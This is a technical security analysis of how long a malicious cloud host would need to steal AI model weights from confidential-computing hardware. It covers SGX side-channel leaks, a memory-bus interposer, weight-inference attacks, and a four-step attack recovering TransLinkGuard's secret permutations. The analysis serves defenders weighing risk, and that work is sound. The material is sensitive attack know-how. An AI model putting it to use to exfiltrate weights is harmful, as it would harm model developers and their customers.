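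The thief can reduce the number of wrong bytes, but not missing ones, by reading the file again. Suppose he reads every byte three times on the fast setting and keeps any value that appears at least twice. If errors are independent, 6.9 percent of the bytes will not have two correct readings. In most of those cases all three readings will differ, so he will know which weights to set to zero. The three fast readings would take 32 years. One slow reading would take 57 years and leave 7.8 percent of the bytes wrong, without showing which ones.

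### Many leaks at once

These times are for a single leak, but a host could run many at once. A thousand machines, each leaking 334.8 bytes per second, would copy 600 GB in 21 days if they divided the work perfectly. At 1.76 kB per second each, they would take four days.

Part of this objection is sound. An attacker who can choose addresses can give each machine a different 600 MB to read. The attack may also scale within a machine. Borrello and colleagues found that the host can run ÆPIC Leak on a different core from the enclave, because the operating system can swap the enclave's pages in and out of protected memory from any core. Each core could then work on different pages. On a 32-core server, perfect scaling would cut the time from 57 years to 21 months.

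It is unclear whether 32 copies of the attack would each keep their full speed. The published rate is for one copy on a four-core laptop chip. Each copy works best with a core to itself, since the neighbouring thread has to keep the wanted data in place. The copies would also swap pages through the same last-level cache and memory, and each copy's traffic would add to the stray data that the attacker has to filter out of the others. Adding cores would probably help a lot at first and less later on, but the published measurements don't show where the gains start to shrink.

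A leak that reached across cores would spare the host some of this trouble. CrossTalk and MMIO Stale Data are two such attacks on Intel chips. *SoK* (van Schaik, Seto et al.), a survey of SGX attacks better known as SGX.Fail, lists the data they expose as the contents of certain control registers, random numbers, and the keys that the processor derives for enclaves. The list does not include ordinary memory, where the weights would be.

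If a thief used a thousand machines, each would have to pass attestation and receive the weight key, so the developer's key server would record a thousand releases. In NVIDIA's design the verifier checks the GPUs as well as the processor, and the reference model needs at least four B200 GPUs, so the thief would need at least 4,000 of them. A hospital or bank that hosts one copy of a model in its own building has far fewer, but a large cloud company has enough. If that company already serves the model on a thousand machines, the thousand key releases would look normal.

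Leaking from many machines in parallel doesn't fill the gaps either. Borrello and colleagues point out that enclaves do not randomise their memory layout. The same program will therefore usually put the same weights at the same positions on every machine, and ÆPIC Leak will miss the same 62.5 percent of the weights on each. A thousand machines would finish copying the reachable 225 GB after about eight days, and running them longer would recover no more weights.

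### Weights in the GPU's memory

A developer might reply that none of these leaks can expose the weights for long, since the weights spend most of their time in GPU memory. Tests by Borrello and colleagues support the first part of this reply. ÆPIC Leak did not pick up values that the processor's built-in graphics unit was working on, or data from devices on the PCI bus, through which servers connect their GPUs.

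That leaves the time when the main processor decrypts the file, about 43 seconds on one core at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured. A leak of 334.8 bytes per second yields 14.4 kB in that time, so a thief would need about 42 million starts to collect 600 GB. Each start that passes attestation involves a key release, and a key server should raise an alarm long before it has sent the same machine its key that many times.

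Restarting lengthens the 57 years, because the leak still has to run for the same number of seconds but is idle for part of each start. If a start takes ten minutes and exposes plaintext for 43 seconds of it, the leak is idle for 93 percent of the time and the copy takes about 790 years. Faster loading hardware makes the copy take even longer, because it exposes the plaintext for less of each start.

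The reply is weakened, however, by the host's control over when the enclave runs. ÆPIC Leak can read the memory of a paused enclave. A host could pause the program partway through loading, read the plaintext then in memory, let the program decrypt the next part and pause it again. Unless the program or the key server detected the delay, the host could extend the 43 seconds for as long as it liked, and copying the weights would again take 57 years from a single start. NVIDIA's design makes this even easier when it leaves readable files in the virtual machine's temporary storage until shutdown.

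Loading the weights briefly therefore protects them well against leaks that only catch data in motion, such as ZombieLoad, but poorly against leaks that read data at rest. For the second kind, the developer's best argument is that the attack may not work on its machines. Borrello and colleagues used two SGX instructions to push an enclave's data through the leaking buffer, and those instructions do not apply to virtual machines. They write that a malicious hypervisor could also use the flaw against the virtual machines it hosts, but they give no rate for this, and the hypervisor would need another way to move the data through the buffer.

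The reply fails altogether for a model that runs on the main processor, as smaller models sometimes do, because its weights stay in the processor's memory for as long as the service runs.

### How long a flaw stays open

The copying time depends on how many leaks the host can run, so it often helps to start with the time available and calculate the rate a thief would need. A thief can use a flaw from the day he learns of it until the developer's key server refuses machines that have it. To copy 600 GB within a year, he needs 19 kB per second in total, and within 30 days he needs 231 kB per second.

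Such a period can last for months. Borrello and colleagues reported ÆPIC Leak to Intel on 8 December 2021, and it became public 244 days later, on 9 August 2022. During that time, only the researchers, Intel, those Intel had told and anyone who had found the flaw independently knew of it. Downfall stayed secret for longer. Moghimi reported it on 24 August 2022 and writes that Intel asked him to say nothing until August 2023.

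The danger continued after publication. When Intel fixes such a flaw in microcode, it also has to change its attestation so that machines without the fix lose their trusted status, a step called trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. Van Schaik and colleagues found that machines with the ÆPIC flaw were still trusted two months after it became public. Intel had planned the recovery for 7 March 2023 at the latest. After the researchers alerted it, Intel moved the date to 29 November 2022 for some platforms and to January 2023 for popular SGX servers and desktops. To show the effect of the delay, the researchers bought an HPE server with an affected Xeon chip and registered it with a commercial blockchain that relies on SGX, and Intel's attestation service accepted it.

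The table shows what a thief would have needed in each of these periods, assuming the leaks scale perfectly and deliver every byte.

| Period | Length | Total rate for 600 GB | Leaks needed at 334.8 B/s | Leaks needed at 1.76 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 30 days | 231 kB/s | 691 | 132 |
| ÆPIC Leak, from publication to the first recovery | 112 days | 62 kB/s | 185 | 35 |
| ÆPIC Leak, from report to publication | 244 days | 28 kB/s | 85 | 16 |
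| One year | 365 days | 19 kB/s | 57 | 11 |
| ÆPIC Leak, from report to the planned recovery | 454 days | 15 kB/s | 46 | 9 |

Two 32-core servers could run all 46 leaks at once if every core leaked at full speed. The 57-year estimate is therefore little reassurance unless other obstacles also stand in the thief's way. With ÆPIC Leak, the main obstacles were the gaps in the leaked data and, for most large models, the use of GPUs and virtual machines. Another flaw might leave no gaps, since Foreshadow and CacheOut could both recover complete pages.

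At Downfall's fastest covert-channel rate, three or four leaks running in parallel could have moved 600 GB during the year the vulnerability was kept secret. At the Ice Lake server's rate, it would have taken about 340 leaks.

Late patches keep machines vulnerable for longer, even when their operators want to stay safe. On older SGX platforms, a machine regains trusted status only through an update to its BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. Van Schaik and colleagues searched six manufacturers' BIOS updates and found about 5,300 that gave a device its first fix for one of six serious SGX flaws. The median manufacturer had a median delay of 52 days after a flaw's publication. HP's median was 25 days and Lenovo's was 125. Intel has since made it possible to install such fixes on newer SGX servers while the operating system is running, which should shorten the delay.

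A malicious host has no reason to install these updates, so patching speed matters mainly because of honest customers. When many of them haven't updated, a developer has to choose between turning them away and trusting machines with a known flaw. Van Schaik and colleagues give the example of PowerDVD, a player for copy-protected films, whose maker chose to trust machines that Intel's service reported as out of date.

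A developer may also replace a model before a thief finishes copying it. DeepSeek replaced the April preview of V4 Pro after about 110 days, and the new version has a different number of parameters, so a thief who had copied half of the old weights could not get the rest from the new ones. Copying all 865 GB of the preview in that time would have required 91 kB per second, or about 270 simultaneous leaks of 334.8 bytes per second each. An old version still has some value, and a host that kept a copy running could go on reading it. But a developer can set a deadline that doesn't depend on Intel by retiring old versions and no longer releasing their keys.

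### What a thief can leave out

Copying fewer bits would also shorten the time in the formula. People who run models on small machines often convert the weights to a lower precision, with little loss of quality. This may not save a thief any time, though, because some models already use low-precision weights. NVIDIA converted DeepSeek V4 Pro to a 4-bit format of its own, and the result scored 89.33 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, against 89.49 for the version it started from. The experts in V4 Pro were already in a 4-bit format, so that small loss is little evidence of how far the file could still shrink. A commenter on Hugging Face, the site where developers publish open weights, wrote that a 4-bit copy of Kimi K3 would be as large as the original. According to NVIDIA's description, Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage on, which is one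 reason K3 works at that precision.

If a developer stores its weights at 16 bits, a thief has more to gain from copying only part of each weight, but has to read the bits in the format in which they are stored. Foreshadow reads single bytes, so an attacker could take only the first byte of each weight and halve the time. In the common bfloat16 format, that byte holds the sign and seven of the eight exponent bits, which fixes the weight's magnitude only to within a factor of four. A proper 4-bit version would be smaller and more accurate. ÆPIC Leak reads four bytes at a time, so skipping every second byte would save no time.

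The thief can't compress the weights before they leak, because only the program inside the enclave can read the plaintext. Attestation has checked that program, and the host can't add a compression step without changing the measurements. The weights therefore leak in whatever form the enclave handles them. The thief can compress the bytes once he has them, but that only saves disk space. An intruder who had taken over the inference server from within, however, could compress the weights or reduce their precision before sending them out, and limits on outbound traffic have to allow for that.

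A partial copy is a more promising idea for mixture-of-experts models. According to DeepSeek's model card, V4 Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token (a short piece of text). At 4 bits each, these parameters would come to about 25 GB, which one leak could read in 2.3 years at 334.8 bytes per second or in 161 days at 1.76 kB per second. But the model uses different experts for different tokens, so a copy with only one set of them would fail on much of its input. Someone who wanted the model for a single subject might get by with the experts it uses most for that subject, but would have to find out which ones those are. The model selects its experts on the GPU, where processor leaks can't reveal the choice.

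### Where the answer changes

These calculations assume that the secret is a whole model. A company's secret is often much smaller, because the company has fine-tuned an existing model with an adapter. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to some of the model's matrices. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, so it can be stored in far fewer numbers than the matrix it corrects.

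A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 correction to it consists of two smaller matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, with 131,072 numbers in all. An adapter with six such corrections in each of 32 layers, stored at 16 bits per number, takes up 50 MB. One leak at 334.8 bytes per second would read that in 41 hours. A model with 60 layers and twice as many rows and columns in each matrix would need an adapter of about 190 MB at the same rank, which would take six and a half days to read.

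| Target | Size | 58 B/s | 334.8 B/s | 1.76 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 50 MB | 10 days | 41 hours | 8 hours |
| Adapter for a larger model | 190 MB | 38 days | 6.6 days | 30 hours |
| Small model, 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 GB | 2.2 years | 138 days | 26 days |
| Reference model | 600 GB | 327 years | 57 years | 10.8 years |

None of these thefts requires a second machine, and stealing the two adapters doesn't require a long-lived flaw either. The gaps in an ÆPIC copy would still spoil an adapter, but an attack with full coverage would avoid this, and an adapter is small enough for a thief to read every byte many times.

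An adapter for a closed model is of little use to a thief who doesn't have that model. But DeepSeek publishes V4 under the MIT licence, so a company may well adapt it with private data, and then the adapter is the only part a thief can't download for free. Being held in GPU memory may not protect the adapter, because a server that hosts adapters for many customers can keep them in main memory and copy each one to the GPU when it is needed. The plaintext then passes through the processor repeatedly during normal service, without a restart or a new key release for the developer to notice.

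## Check for attacks that a byte rate does not describe

Every copying time so far is a file size divided by a leakage rate, but some attacks can't be measured that way. A host may get the processor to decrypt an enclave's memory for it, or work out the weights by watching the model compute. In some designs the host already has the weights in scrambled form and needs only a small secret to unscramble them. A developer has to rule out these attacks before relying on a figure like 57 years.

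### A circuit board on the memory bus

The host can open the server's case and put its own hardware between the processor and the memory. De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues (2025) did this in *Battering RAM* with a small circuit board, built for about 50 dollars, that fits between a memory module and its socket. While the machine starts, the board passes all signals through unchanged, so the start-up checks detect nothing wrong. Later the host flips a switch, and the board alters addresses on their way to the memory chips, so that two addresses the processor treats as separate lead to the same place on the chips.

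On server SGX, the host can use this to read enclave memory. The memory encryption there is deterministic and uses one key for all the enclaves on the machine, so a page of ciphertext decrypts correctly when any enclave reads it at the address where the victim wrote it. In principle, the host can copy the victim's ciphertext through the second address, give the original address to its own enclave, put the ciphertext back and have that enclave read the page, which the processor decrypts. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that they could read and write plaintext anywhere in a victim enclave's memory.

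An attacker with this kind of access chooses the address and gets whole pages, with no stray values to filter out. The headline result is about access and does not include a copying speed, so the speed has to be estimated. Copying the 600 GB reference model in a week would require 1 MB per second, or one 4 KB page about every four milliseconds. An ordinary DDR4 memory channel carries 25.6 GB per second, and the host's work on each page (copying it, reassigning its address, switching the board) should take far less than a millisecond. A rate of 1 MB per second therefore looks modest, though this is an estimate, not a measurement. At 10 MB per second, the copy would take 17 hours.

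The claim that bulk theft is unrealistic no longer holds for a model whose weights sit in SGX memory on a DDR4 server. The claim is stronger elsewhere. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP encrypt each virtual machine's memory under its own key, so ciphertext moved into another virtual machine decrypts to nonsense. On SEV-SNP, however, the team used the board to defeat attestation, which endangers the weights through the key server. The board also cannot reach GPU memory, because the memory chips of an H100 or a Blackwell GPU sit in the same package as the processor and have no socket.

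The board works only with DDR4, while current servers use DDR5. This offers limited reassurance, because TEE.fail tapped a DDR5 bus in 2025, as WireTap had tapped a DDR4 one, although both only recorded ciphertext. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA regard attacks of this kind as outside what their products defend against.

### Weights inferred from a running model

A host can also learn about weights without reading the memory that holds them, because the weights affect what the program does. Each neuron adds a constant bias to its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function, a simple non-linear formula. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered weights from which path an SGX program's code takes when it computes that function.

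Many activation functions use the exponential function, and the usual code for it stops early if the result would be too large to store. The host can detect this with a tool called SGX-Step, which lets it interrupt an enclave after every instruction and note which memory page the enclave touched, so it can count how many instructions each neuron needs. In the maths library that Intel supplies for enclaves, the early stop begins at an input of 88.72168. If a neuron had a single weight and no bias, and the early stop began when the attacker's input reached 3.2164, the weight would be 88.72168 / 3.2164, or about 27.58.

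A real neuron has several weights and a bias, so each such boundary gives one linear equation with several unknowns. The attacker finds as many boundaries as there are unknowns and solves the system. Finding each boundary takes a binary search, and each step of the search runs the model once.

The main victim was a network that predicts insurance costs. Its first layer has 11 inputs and 100 neurons, and holds 1,200 of the network's 2,221 weights and biases. With 20 search steps per unknown, or 24,000 runs, the average error fell below 1 percent, but some values were still off by as much as 4.5. At 30 steps the largest error was 0.15, and more steps hardly improved it. Spielman and colleagues suspect that the equations become numerically unstable for neurons with very small weights.

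At about 20 runs per weight, recovering 600 billion weights would take 12 trillion runs. A host would need 380 years at a thousand runs per second, which is an implausible speed when it interrupts the program after every instruction. Each run reveals the state of every neuron in a layer, so a cleverer search might need far fewer runs, but even a thousandfold reduction would leave 12 billion.

Depth is a harder obstacle than the number of runs. The attacker has to feed chosen numbers into the layer under attack, and earlier layers restrict what can reach it. In a second, smaller network, the team recovered the first layer but not the next. For one neuron in the second layer they found 35 boundaries, seven times the number of unknowns, but could not solve for the weights because they didn't know the signs. In a language model, the attacker can't freely choose even the first layer's input, because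 each input token selects a fixed list of numbers. Language models also normalise the numbers between layers, which Spielman and colleagues expect to make their fast search less effective.

The weakness is common in software that runs on the main processor. Spielman and colleagues found it in PyTorch's sigmoid function, for example. PyTorch's softmax function is safe only if the processor reports that it supports certain vector instructions. Inside an SGX enclave, that report usually comes through the host, which can falsify it to make the program use the leaky version.

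### A substitute in place of a copy

A thief may not need the original weights if other weights do the same job. *HyperTheft*, a 2024 paper by Yuan, Liu and colleagues, produces such a substitute from the ciphertext that a model leaves in memory while it runs. The host watches each memory address and records a 1 when two successive writes give the same ciphertext and a 0 when they differ. The repeats come from intermediate results, not from the weights themselves, which the program has already loaded. ReLU, a popular activation function, turns every negative number into zero, so the program often writes the same value to the same address twice in a row, and which results repeat depends on the weights.

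That record contains far too little information to calculate individual weights. Yuan and colleagues instead train a generator, a neural network that takes the record as input and outputs a full set of weights for a substitute model. For image classifiers, they created up to 28 small tasks, such as telling one kind of picture from another, and trained their own network for each. They recorded each network's ciphertext pattern and taught the generator to produce weights that solved the same task. The victims' tasks were not among the training tasks. Training took 30 rounds of 15 minutes, or seven and a half hours, on one consumer GPU, and the attacker has to do it only once.

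One run of the victim model was enough to attack a two-way classifier or a price predictor, and ten runs were enough for a ten-way classifier. For two-way classifiers, the substitute models generated from the recordings were right 77 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 90 to 98 percent for the victims. On ten classes, a shallow substitute was right only 68 to 73 percent of the time, but a vote among 21 substitutes generated from the same recordings was right 91 to 94 percent of the time, about as often as the victim.

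These are strong results for so little information, but the test conditions were favourable. The team simulated the ciphertext recordings for all victims except a vision transformer. For that model, they used a real attack tool for AMD SEV and recovered only the attention layers, the part they assumed the enclave would protect. On programs that both the simulation and the real tool could handle, the recordings were identical. The attack also kept working when the team discarded 63 of every 64 writes.

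Two features of the method make it hard to steal a large language model this way. The generator needs an output for every weight of the substitute, so a generator for 600 billion weights would be larger than the model being stolen. The attacker would also first have to train a couple of dozen models of the substitute's size, and someone who can do that for a frontier model has little reason to steal one. The method is a real threat to narrow models. Substitutes for a chest X-ray classifier reached 83 to 89 percent accuracy without any images of the diseases in question.

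The host also needs to see the ciphertext. In the AMD SEV setup that Yuan and colleagues attacked, the hypervisor could read it in software. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, NDSS, February 2026) points out that even an administrator can't read SGX ciphertext, so the attacker would have to tap the memory bus and cope with noise. The paper also considers it unclear how SGX uses deterministic encryption on servers. *Battering RAM* has since removed much of that doubt, because its attack depends on the encryption being deterministic. However, a host that can tap the bus of an SGX server might do better to read the plaintext directly. When a model runs on a GPU, most of the intermediate results that HyperTheft relies on never reach main memory.

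### Weights in a GPU's radio emissions

Unlike the attacks above, *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) targets the GPU. It recovered parameters of convolutional networks, the usual type for image recognition, by using an antenna to pick up electromagnetic emissions from Nvidia Jetson devices. These are small computers with a GPU that companies build into robots, cameras and similar products. The attacker needs physical control of the device.

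A convolution adds up many products of inputs and weights, and the GPU calculates this sum in steps. Each partial sum depends on only one or a few weights that the attacker doesn't yet know. For each possible value of those weights, the attacker can predict how the partial sum would vary over many inputs and see which prediction best matches the recorded emissions. This is a standard method for extracting cryptographic keys, and it recovers the secret one small piece at a time.

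A key has 16 or 32 such pieces if the attacker recovers it byte by byte, while the reference model has 600 billion weights. To finish within a year, the attacker would have to recover 19,000 weights every second. The matrix multiplications in a language model also consist of partial sums, so the same principle could apply to a data-centre GPU. But such a GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once, and their emissions overlap, which should make each weight harder to recover than on a Jetson. A cloud company could spread the measurements over many GPUs that hold the same model, but the Jetson result is no evidence that this would bring the rate anywhere near what the theft requires.

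The next table sets the three attacks side by side.

| | Spielman and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Horvath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | SGX network with 2,221 parameters | Image classifiers and a price predictor, with the enclave protecting all or part of the model | Convolutional networks on Jetson devices |
| Access | Control of the operating system, free choice of inputs | Control of the hypervisor on AMD SEV; a bus tap on SGX | Physical control of the device |
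| Effort | 24,000 runs for one layer | One to ten runs, after 7.5 hours of training | Recordings of many runs |
| Result | First layer, average error below 1% | Substitute with 68–97% accuracy | Actual parameters |
| Main obstacle at 600 billion weights | Deeper layers; 12 trillion runs | Generator larger than the model | Cost grows with every weight |

### What the wider literature recovers

Most attacks in this field target something much smaller than the weights. Spielman and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Park and colleagues show how a host can extract the architecture from an SGX enclave. They also use SGX-Step, but they time each instruction instead of only counting. Different layers call different functions, and each function has its own sequence of timings. A neural network trained on 300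 random models recognises the functions, and a second, statistical model then counts how often each loop inside them repeats, which gives the layer sizes.

They attacked 100 other random models, each built with three software libraries. The attack recovered 97.3 percent of the architecture's components with Darknet, 96.4 percent with TensorFlow Lite and 93.6 percent with ONNX Runtime. A thief can't run a model with only its architecture, but knowing the architecture helps with other attacks. Park and colleagues used their own stand-in model to alter images so they would fool LeNet, an image classifier. The images fooled LeNet 57.8 percent of the time when the stand-in had the recovered architecture, and at most 34 percent when it had a different, well-known one.

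Park and colleagues compare their attack, DLS, with seven earlier ones. DeepRecon, Cache Telepathy, DeepCache and GANRED observe the processor's caches. DeepTheft and an attack by Zhang and colleagues use the power readings that Intel processors provide to software. HyperTheft uses ciphertext, and DLS uses instruction timings.

| Attack | Protection it was built for | What it recovers | Models it works on |
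|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRecon | None | Architecture | Any |
| Cache Telepathy | None | Architecture | Those using a known matrix-multiplication routine |
| DeepCache | None | Architecture | Those that a compiler has optimised |
| GANRED | None | Architecture | Any |
| DeepTheft | None | Architecture | Any |
| HyperTheft | AMD SEV | Function | Any |
| Zhang and colleagues | Intel SGX | Parameters | Those with ReLU only |
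| DLS | Intel SGX | Architecture | Any |

Six of the eight attacks recover only the architecture, and five of those six did not target an enclave. DeepRecon, for example, relies on memory that attacker and victim share, which SGX forbids. In the comparison, only the attack by Zhang and colleagues recovers parameters from an enclave, and Intel has since changed its microcode to make power readings less precise on machines with SGX switched on. The attack by Spielman and colleagues is another of this kind, but it isn't in the comparison. None of this is evidence that anyone can infer a large model's weights from the way it runs.

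### A scrambled model and a small secret

In all these attacks the host has to learn something about each weight. In some designs it already has nearly all the information, because the developer puts scrambled weights on an ordinary GPU and keeps only the key in an enclave on the main processor. These designs are meant for machines whose GPU has no hardware isolation, such as phones or servers with older cards. They use the GPU because the enclave is too slow to run a large model by itself.

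*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) breaks a design of this type. Its example is TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the rows and columns of each weight matrix in a secret order. The GPU multiplies by the shuffled matrix, and the result is correct only if the input is shuffled to match, so the enclave shuffles the input before passing it on. To hide the order from the host, the enclave first adds random noise to the input, and it subtracts the effect of that noise from the GPU's result.

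If the noise is m and the matrix is W, the enclave has to know mW to subtract it. Calculating mW again for each input means doing the same multiplication that the enclave had given to the GPU. On the smallest model tested, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this took over 70 milliseconds per layer. The user waited 187 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.61 seconds with a shortcut.

The shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors, n₁ to n_K, and their products with W at the start. For each input the enclave picks random coefficients α₁ to α_K and calculates

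m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K and mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_K W).

With K = 10, this is some 300 times faster than the full multiplication. But all the noise the enclave can ever produce is now a mixture of the same ten vectors, and the host can remove it in four steps:

1. The host sends the enclave an input consisting only of zeros, ten times or slightly more. Each reply contains nothing but shuffled noise. Together, the replies span the whole space in which the noise can lie.
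2. From them it calculates a filter, C = I − QQᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the noise space. Multiplying any of the noise by C gives zero.
3. It sends an input with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. The reply is the 1, moved to its secret new position, plus noise. The filter removes the noise and leaves one column of C, and the number of that column is the new position.
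4. It repeats this for every position, until it knows the whole order.

The same procedure on the enclave's other shuffling step gives the second secret order in each layer, and the host can then unscramble all the weights it already has. The attack works even though Saini and colleagues assume that the enclave's isolation is perfect and that no side channel exists.

The table gives their times for finding the larger of the two orders in one layer. The last column shows these times multiplied by the number of layers in each model.

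| Model | Positions to find | Inputs sent | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes | 15 hours |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes | 34 hours |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes | 8.8 days |

The time grows roughly with the square of the number of positions, so the second, smaller order should add about a tenth. The attack program used a single processor thread, and Saini and colleagues expect it to run much faster in parallel. A side channel would have to leak 530 kB per second to extract 405 GB in 8.8 days, about 1,600 times the more careful rate of ÆPIC Leak.

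The stolen copy is exact because the host has put the original numbers back in order. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the rebuilt 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.34 percent, the same as the original. It also ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer had to wait for the enclave.

Some obvious repairs don't help. Adding noise vectors slows the attack only in proportion to their number, and a small enclave has little memory for them. An enclave with 128 MB could hold at most 56 per layer for the 8-billion-parameter model. Mixing a random selection of the vectors each time only increases the number of replies the host needs to see the whole space. Limiting requests also looks unpromising, because the enclave normally handles one such input per layer for each token, so 14,346 of them are no more than a long conversation produces. Using fresh noise does prevent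 the attack, but it runs 37 to 55 times slower.

Saini and colleagues took these times from a simulation of the protocol, not a commercial product. They also added the shortcut to TransLinkGuard themselves, arguing that the design is too slow for language models without it. Another design, Soter, does use prepared vectors, but to check the GPU's calculations. The same weakness let the team tell these checks from real data, so a host could falsify results unnoticed. The team showed that the shortcut is unsafe wherever it appears, but it is unclear how many deployed systems use it to hide weights.

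NVIDIA's confidential GPUs avoid the problem because they need no scrambling. A developer who uses an ordinary GPU has to protect the secret scrambling orders, which are small. Stored as compactly as possible, they take up about 880 kB for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 15 MB for the 405-billion-parameter model. Even if the noise were perfect, a leak of 334.8 bytes per second that reached every byte of the enclave could read the first set in 44 minutes and the second in under 13 hours.

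## Compare the time needed to extract a key

The reference model is 37.5 billion times as large as a 16-byte weight key. At ÆPIC Leak's more careful rate of 334.8 bytes per second, reading 16 bytes would take about 0.05 seconds. ÆPIC Leak took 1.35 seconds to extract a key of this size, and other published key thefts took 10 to 90 seconds. Although extracting a key takes longer per byte than copying memory in bulk, a thief can find and repair errors in a key but not in weights.

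### Keys taken from test programs

Borrello and colleagues first attacked a sample enclave that decrypts data with Intel's cryptography library. The program loads its AES key into a register to calculate the round keys. The host interrupts the enclave at that moment, the processor saves the registers to enclave memory, and the attack reads them there. ÆPIC Leak misses the first four bytes of every 16, so it recovers 12 bytes of the key. The host can get the other four from a second function in the same library or try every possible value. A desktop Core i9-12900K tested 403 million keys per second, so the search takes at most 10.7 seconds.

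The team ran the attack once on each of 100 random keys. Runs took 1.35 seconds on average, and 94 of them recovered the key. In the other six, the attack picked up data from another program. The average is too short for every run to have included a search for four missing bytes, so the second function probably supplied those bytes most of the time.

An RSA key took much longer. An RSA private key includes several secret numbers. In the 1024-bit version that the team attacked, four of these are 64 bytes long, and any one of them is enough to calculate the rest. In 72 of 100 runs, the attack recovered at least one of the four, and it took 81.81 seconds on average. The numbers pass through a register that holds only eight bytes, so the host has to stop the enclave many times. In 18 runs the host failed to stop it at the right instruction, and in ten the attack collected data from other processes.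 RSA could matter to a developer during key release if the enclave's one-time key pair is RSA. Current RSA keys are at least twice as long and would probably take at least twice as long to extract.

Moghimi used Downfall to steal AES keys from one ordinary virtual machine while attacking from another on the same core. The victim was encrypting a stream of random data with OpenSSL, a common cryptography tool. The attacker spent five seconds collecting the first halves of the round keys and five seconds collecting the second halves, then discarded every value that appeared fewer than 16 times. Combining the remaining halves gave somewhat more than a hundred candidates for an AES-128 key, or about 65,000 for an AES-256 key. The attacker then tested the candidates on a block with known plaintext and ciphertext.

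Moghimi tested 100 different keys of each length. The first run recovered all of the AES-128 keys and 86 of the AES-256 keys. In the failed runs, part of the key had not appeared often enough in the ten seconds, so he repeated the attack until he had the key.

### Keys taken from Intel's own enclaves

Sample programs are easy targets, so the quoting enclave, which Intel wrote to guard the attestation key, is a better test. In most attacks on it, the host extracts the enclave's sealing key and then uses it to decrypt the stored attestation key.

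In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) extracted full keys from Intel's enclaves and confirmed that the keys were correct by forging attestation responses. Van Bulck and colleagues (2019) add that these enclaves erase sensitive data as soon as they can, but this did not prevent the theft. The 2019 article gives no extraction times.

In *SGXPECTRE*, Chen, Chen and colleagues extracted the same two keys through a different kind of leak. A processor guesses where a branch in a program will lead and starts running the code there. The host can train this guess from outside the enclave, so that the enclave briefly runs the wrong part of its own code on memory addresses the host has chosen. This leaves traces in the cache that reveal a byte of enclave memory. The attack needs certain patterns in the victim's code, which the team found in all three enclave development kits they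 examined.

Each read in Chen and colleagues' attack involves four bytes, which have 4.3 billion possible values, too many to watch for in the cache. The attacker must therefore already know three of the bytes to learn the fourth, then moves along one byte and repeats the process. The attack can start in unused memory, whose contents are predictable. Reading 184 bytes of saved registers took between 414 and 3,677 seconds, with an average of 6.6 seconds per byte. Chen and colleagues give no time for the sealing key, but at this average its 16 bytes would take 106 seconds, and the 600 GB of weights would take about 125,000 years.

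SGAxe recovered the sealing and attestation keys of Intel's production quoting enclave, on a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as trustworthy. Van Schaik and colleagues write that they recovered the sealing key "within seconds" on an ordinary laptop, but this covers only the calculation that turned the leaked bytes into a key. They do not say how long the leak took.

Two of the attacks on test programs also yielded sealing keys. Moghimi extracted one from an enclave that used the sealing function in Intel's developer kit, on a processor in the most secure configuration that Intel offered for it, with hyperthreading off. He spent ten seconds on each of the key's four 4-byte pieces and chose the most frequent value. Sometimes an unrelated value was more frequent and he had to run the attack again. He could recognize these unrelated values because the pieces of a key look random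 and most other register contents do not.

Borrello and colleagues extracted the quoting enclave's sealing key and used it to decrypt the attestation key. They don't report a separate time for this. They write in their summary that all their key extractions, including RSA, finished "within a few seconds", but they report an average of 82 seconds for RSA. They read the sealing key the same way as the AES key in the sample enclave, so the 1.35 seconds for the AES key is a reasonable estimate for that part of the attack.

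| Attack | Key | Victim | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ÆPIC Leak | AES-128 | Sample enclave | 1.35 s on average | 94 of 100 |
| ÆPIC Leak | RSA-1024 | Sample enclave | 81.81 s on average | 72 of 100 |
| ÆPIC Leak | Sealing, attestation | Quoting enclave | No separate time | Keys recovered, no rate |
| Downfall | AES-128 | OpenSSL in another virtual machine | 10 s | 100 of 100 |
| Downfall | AES-256 | OpenSSL in another virtual machine | 10 s | 86 of 100 |
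| Downfall | Sealing | Enclave with Intel's sealing function | 40 s, sometimes repeated | Key recovered, no rate |
| SgxPectre | Sealing, attestation | Quoting enclave | None given; about 106 s at its average speed | Keys recovered, no rate |
| SGAxe | Sealing, attestation | Quoting enclave | None given for the leak | Keys recovered after five runs |
| Foreshadow | Sealing, attestation | Quoting enclave | None in the 2019 article | Keys recovered, no rate |

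None of these researchers attacked a weight key or a machine protected by Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. But a weight key is an AES key that a program uses on the main processor, like the AES keys in the table. If a leak of this kind exists on the developer's machines, there is little reason to expect the weight key to take much longer to extract.

### Why a key survives noise

AES works on 16-byte blocks, so decrypting the reference model takes 37.5 billion block operations, all with the same round keys. An attacker who samples the processor's buffers during decryption sees the round keys repeatedly, but each block of weights is decrypted only once. Moghimi's attack depends on this difference, since it identified the round keys as the values that repeated while OpenSSL's random data changed with every block.

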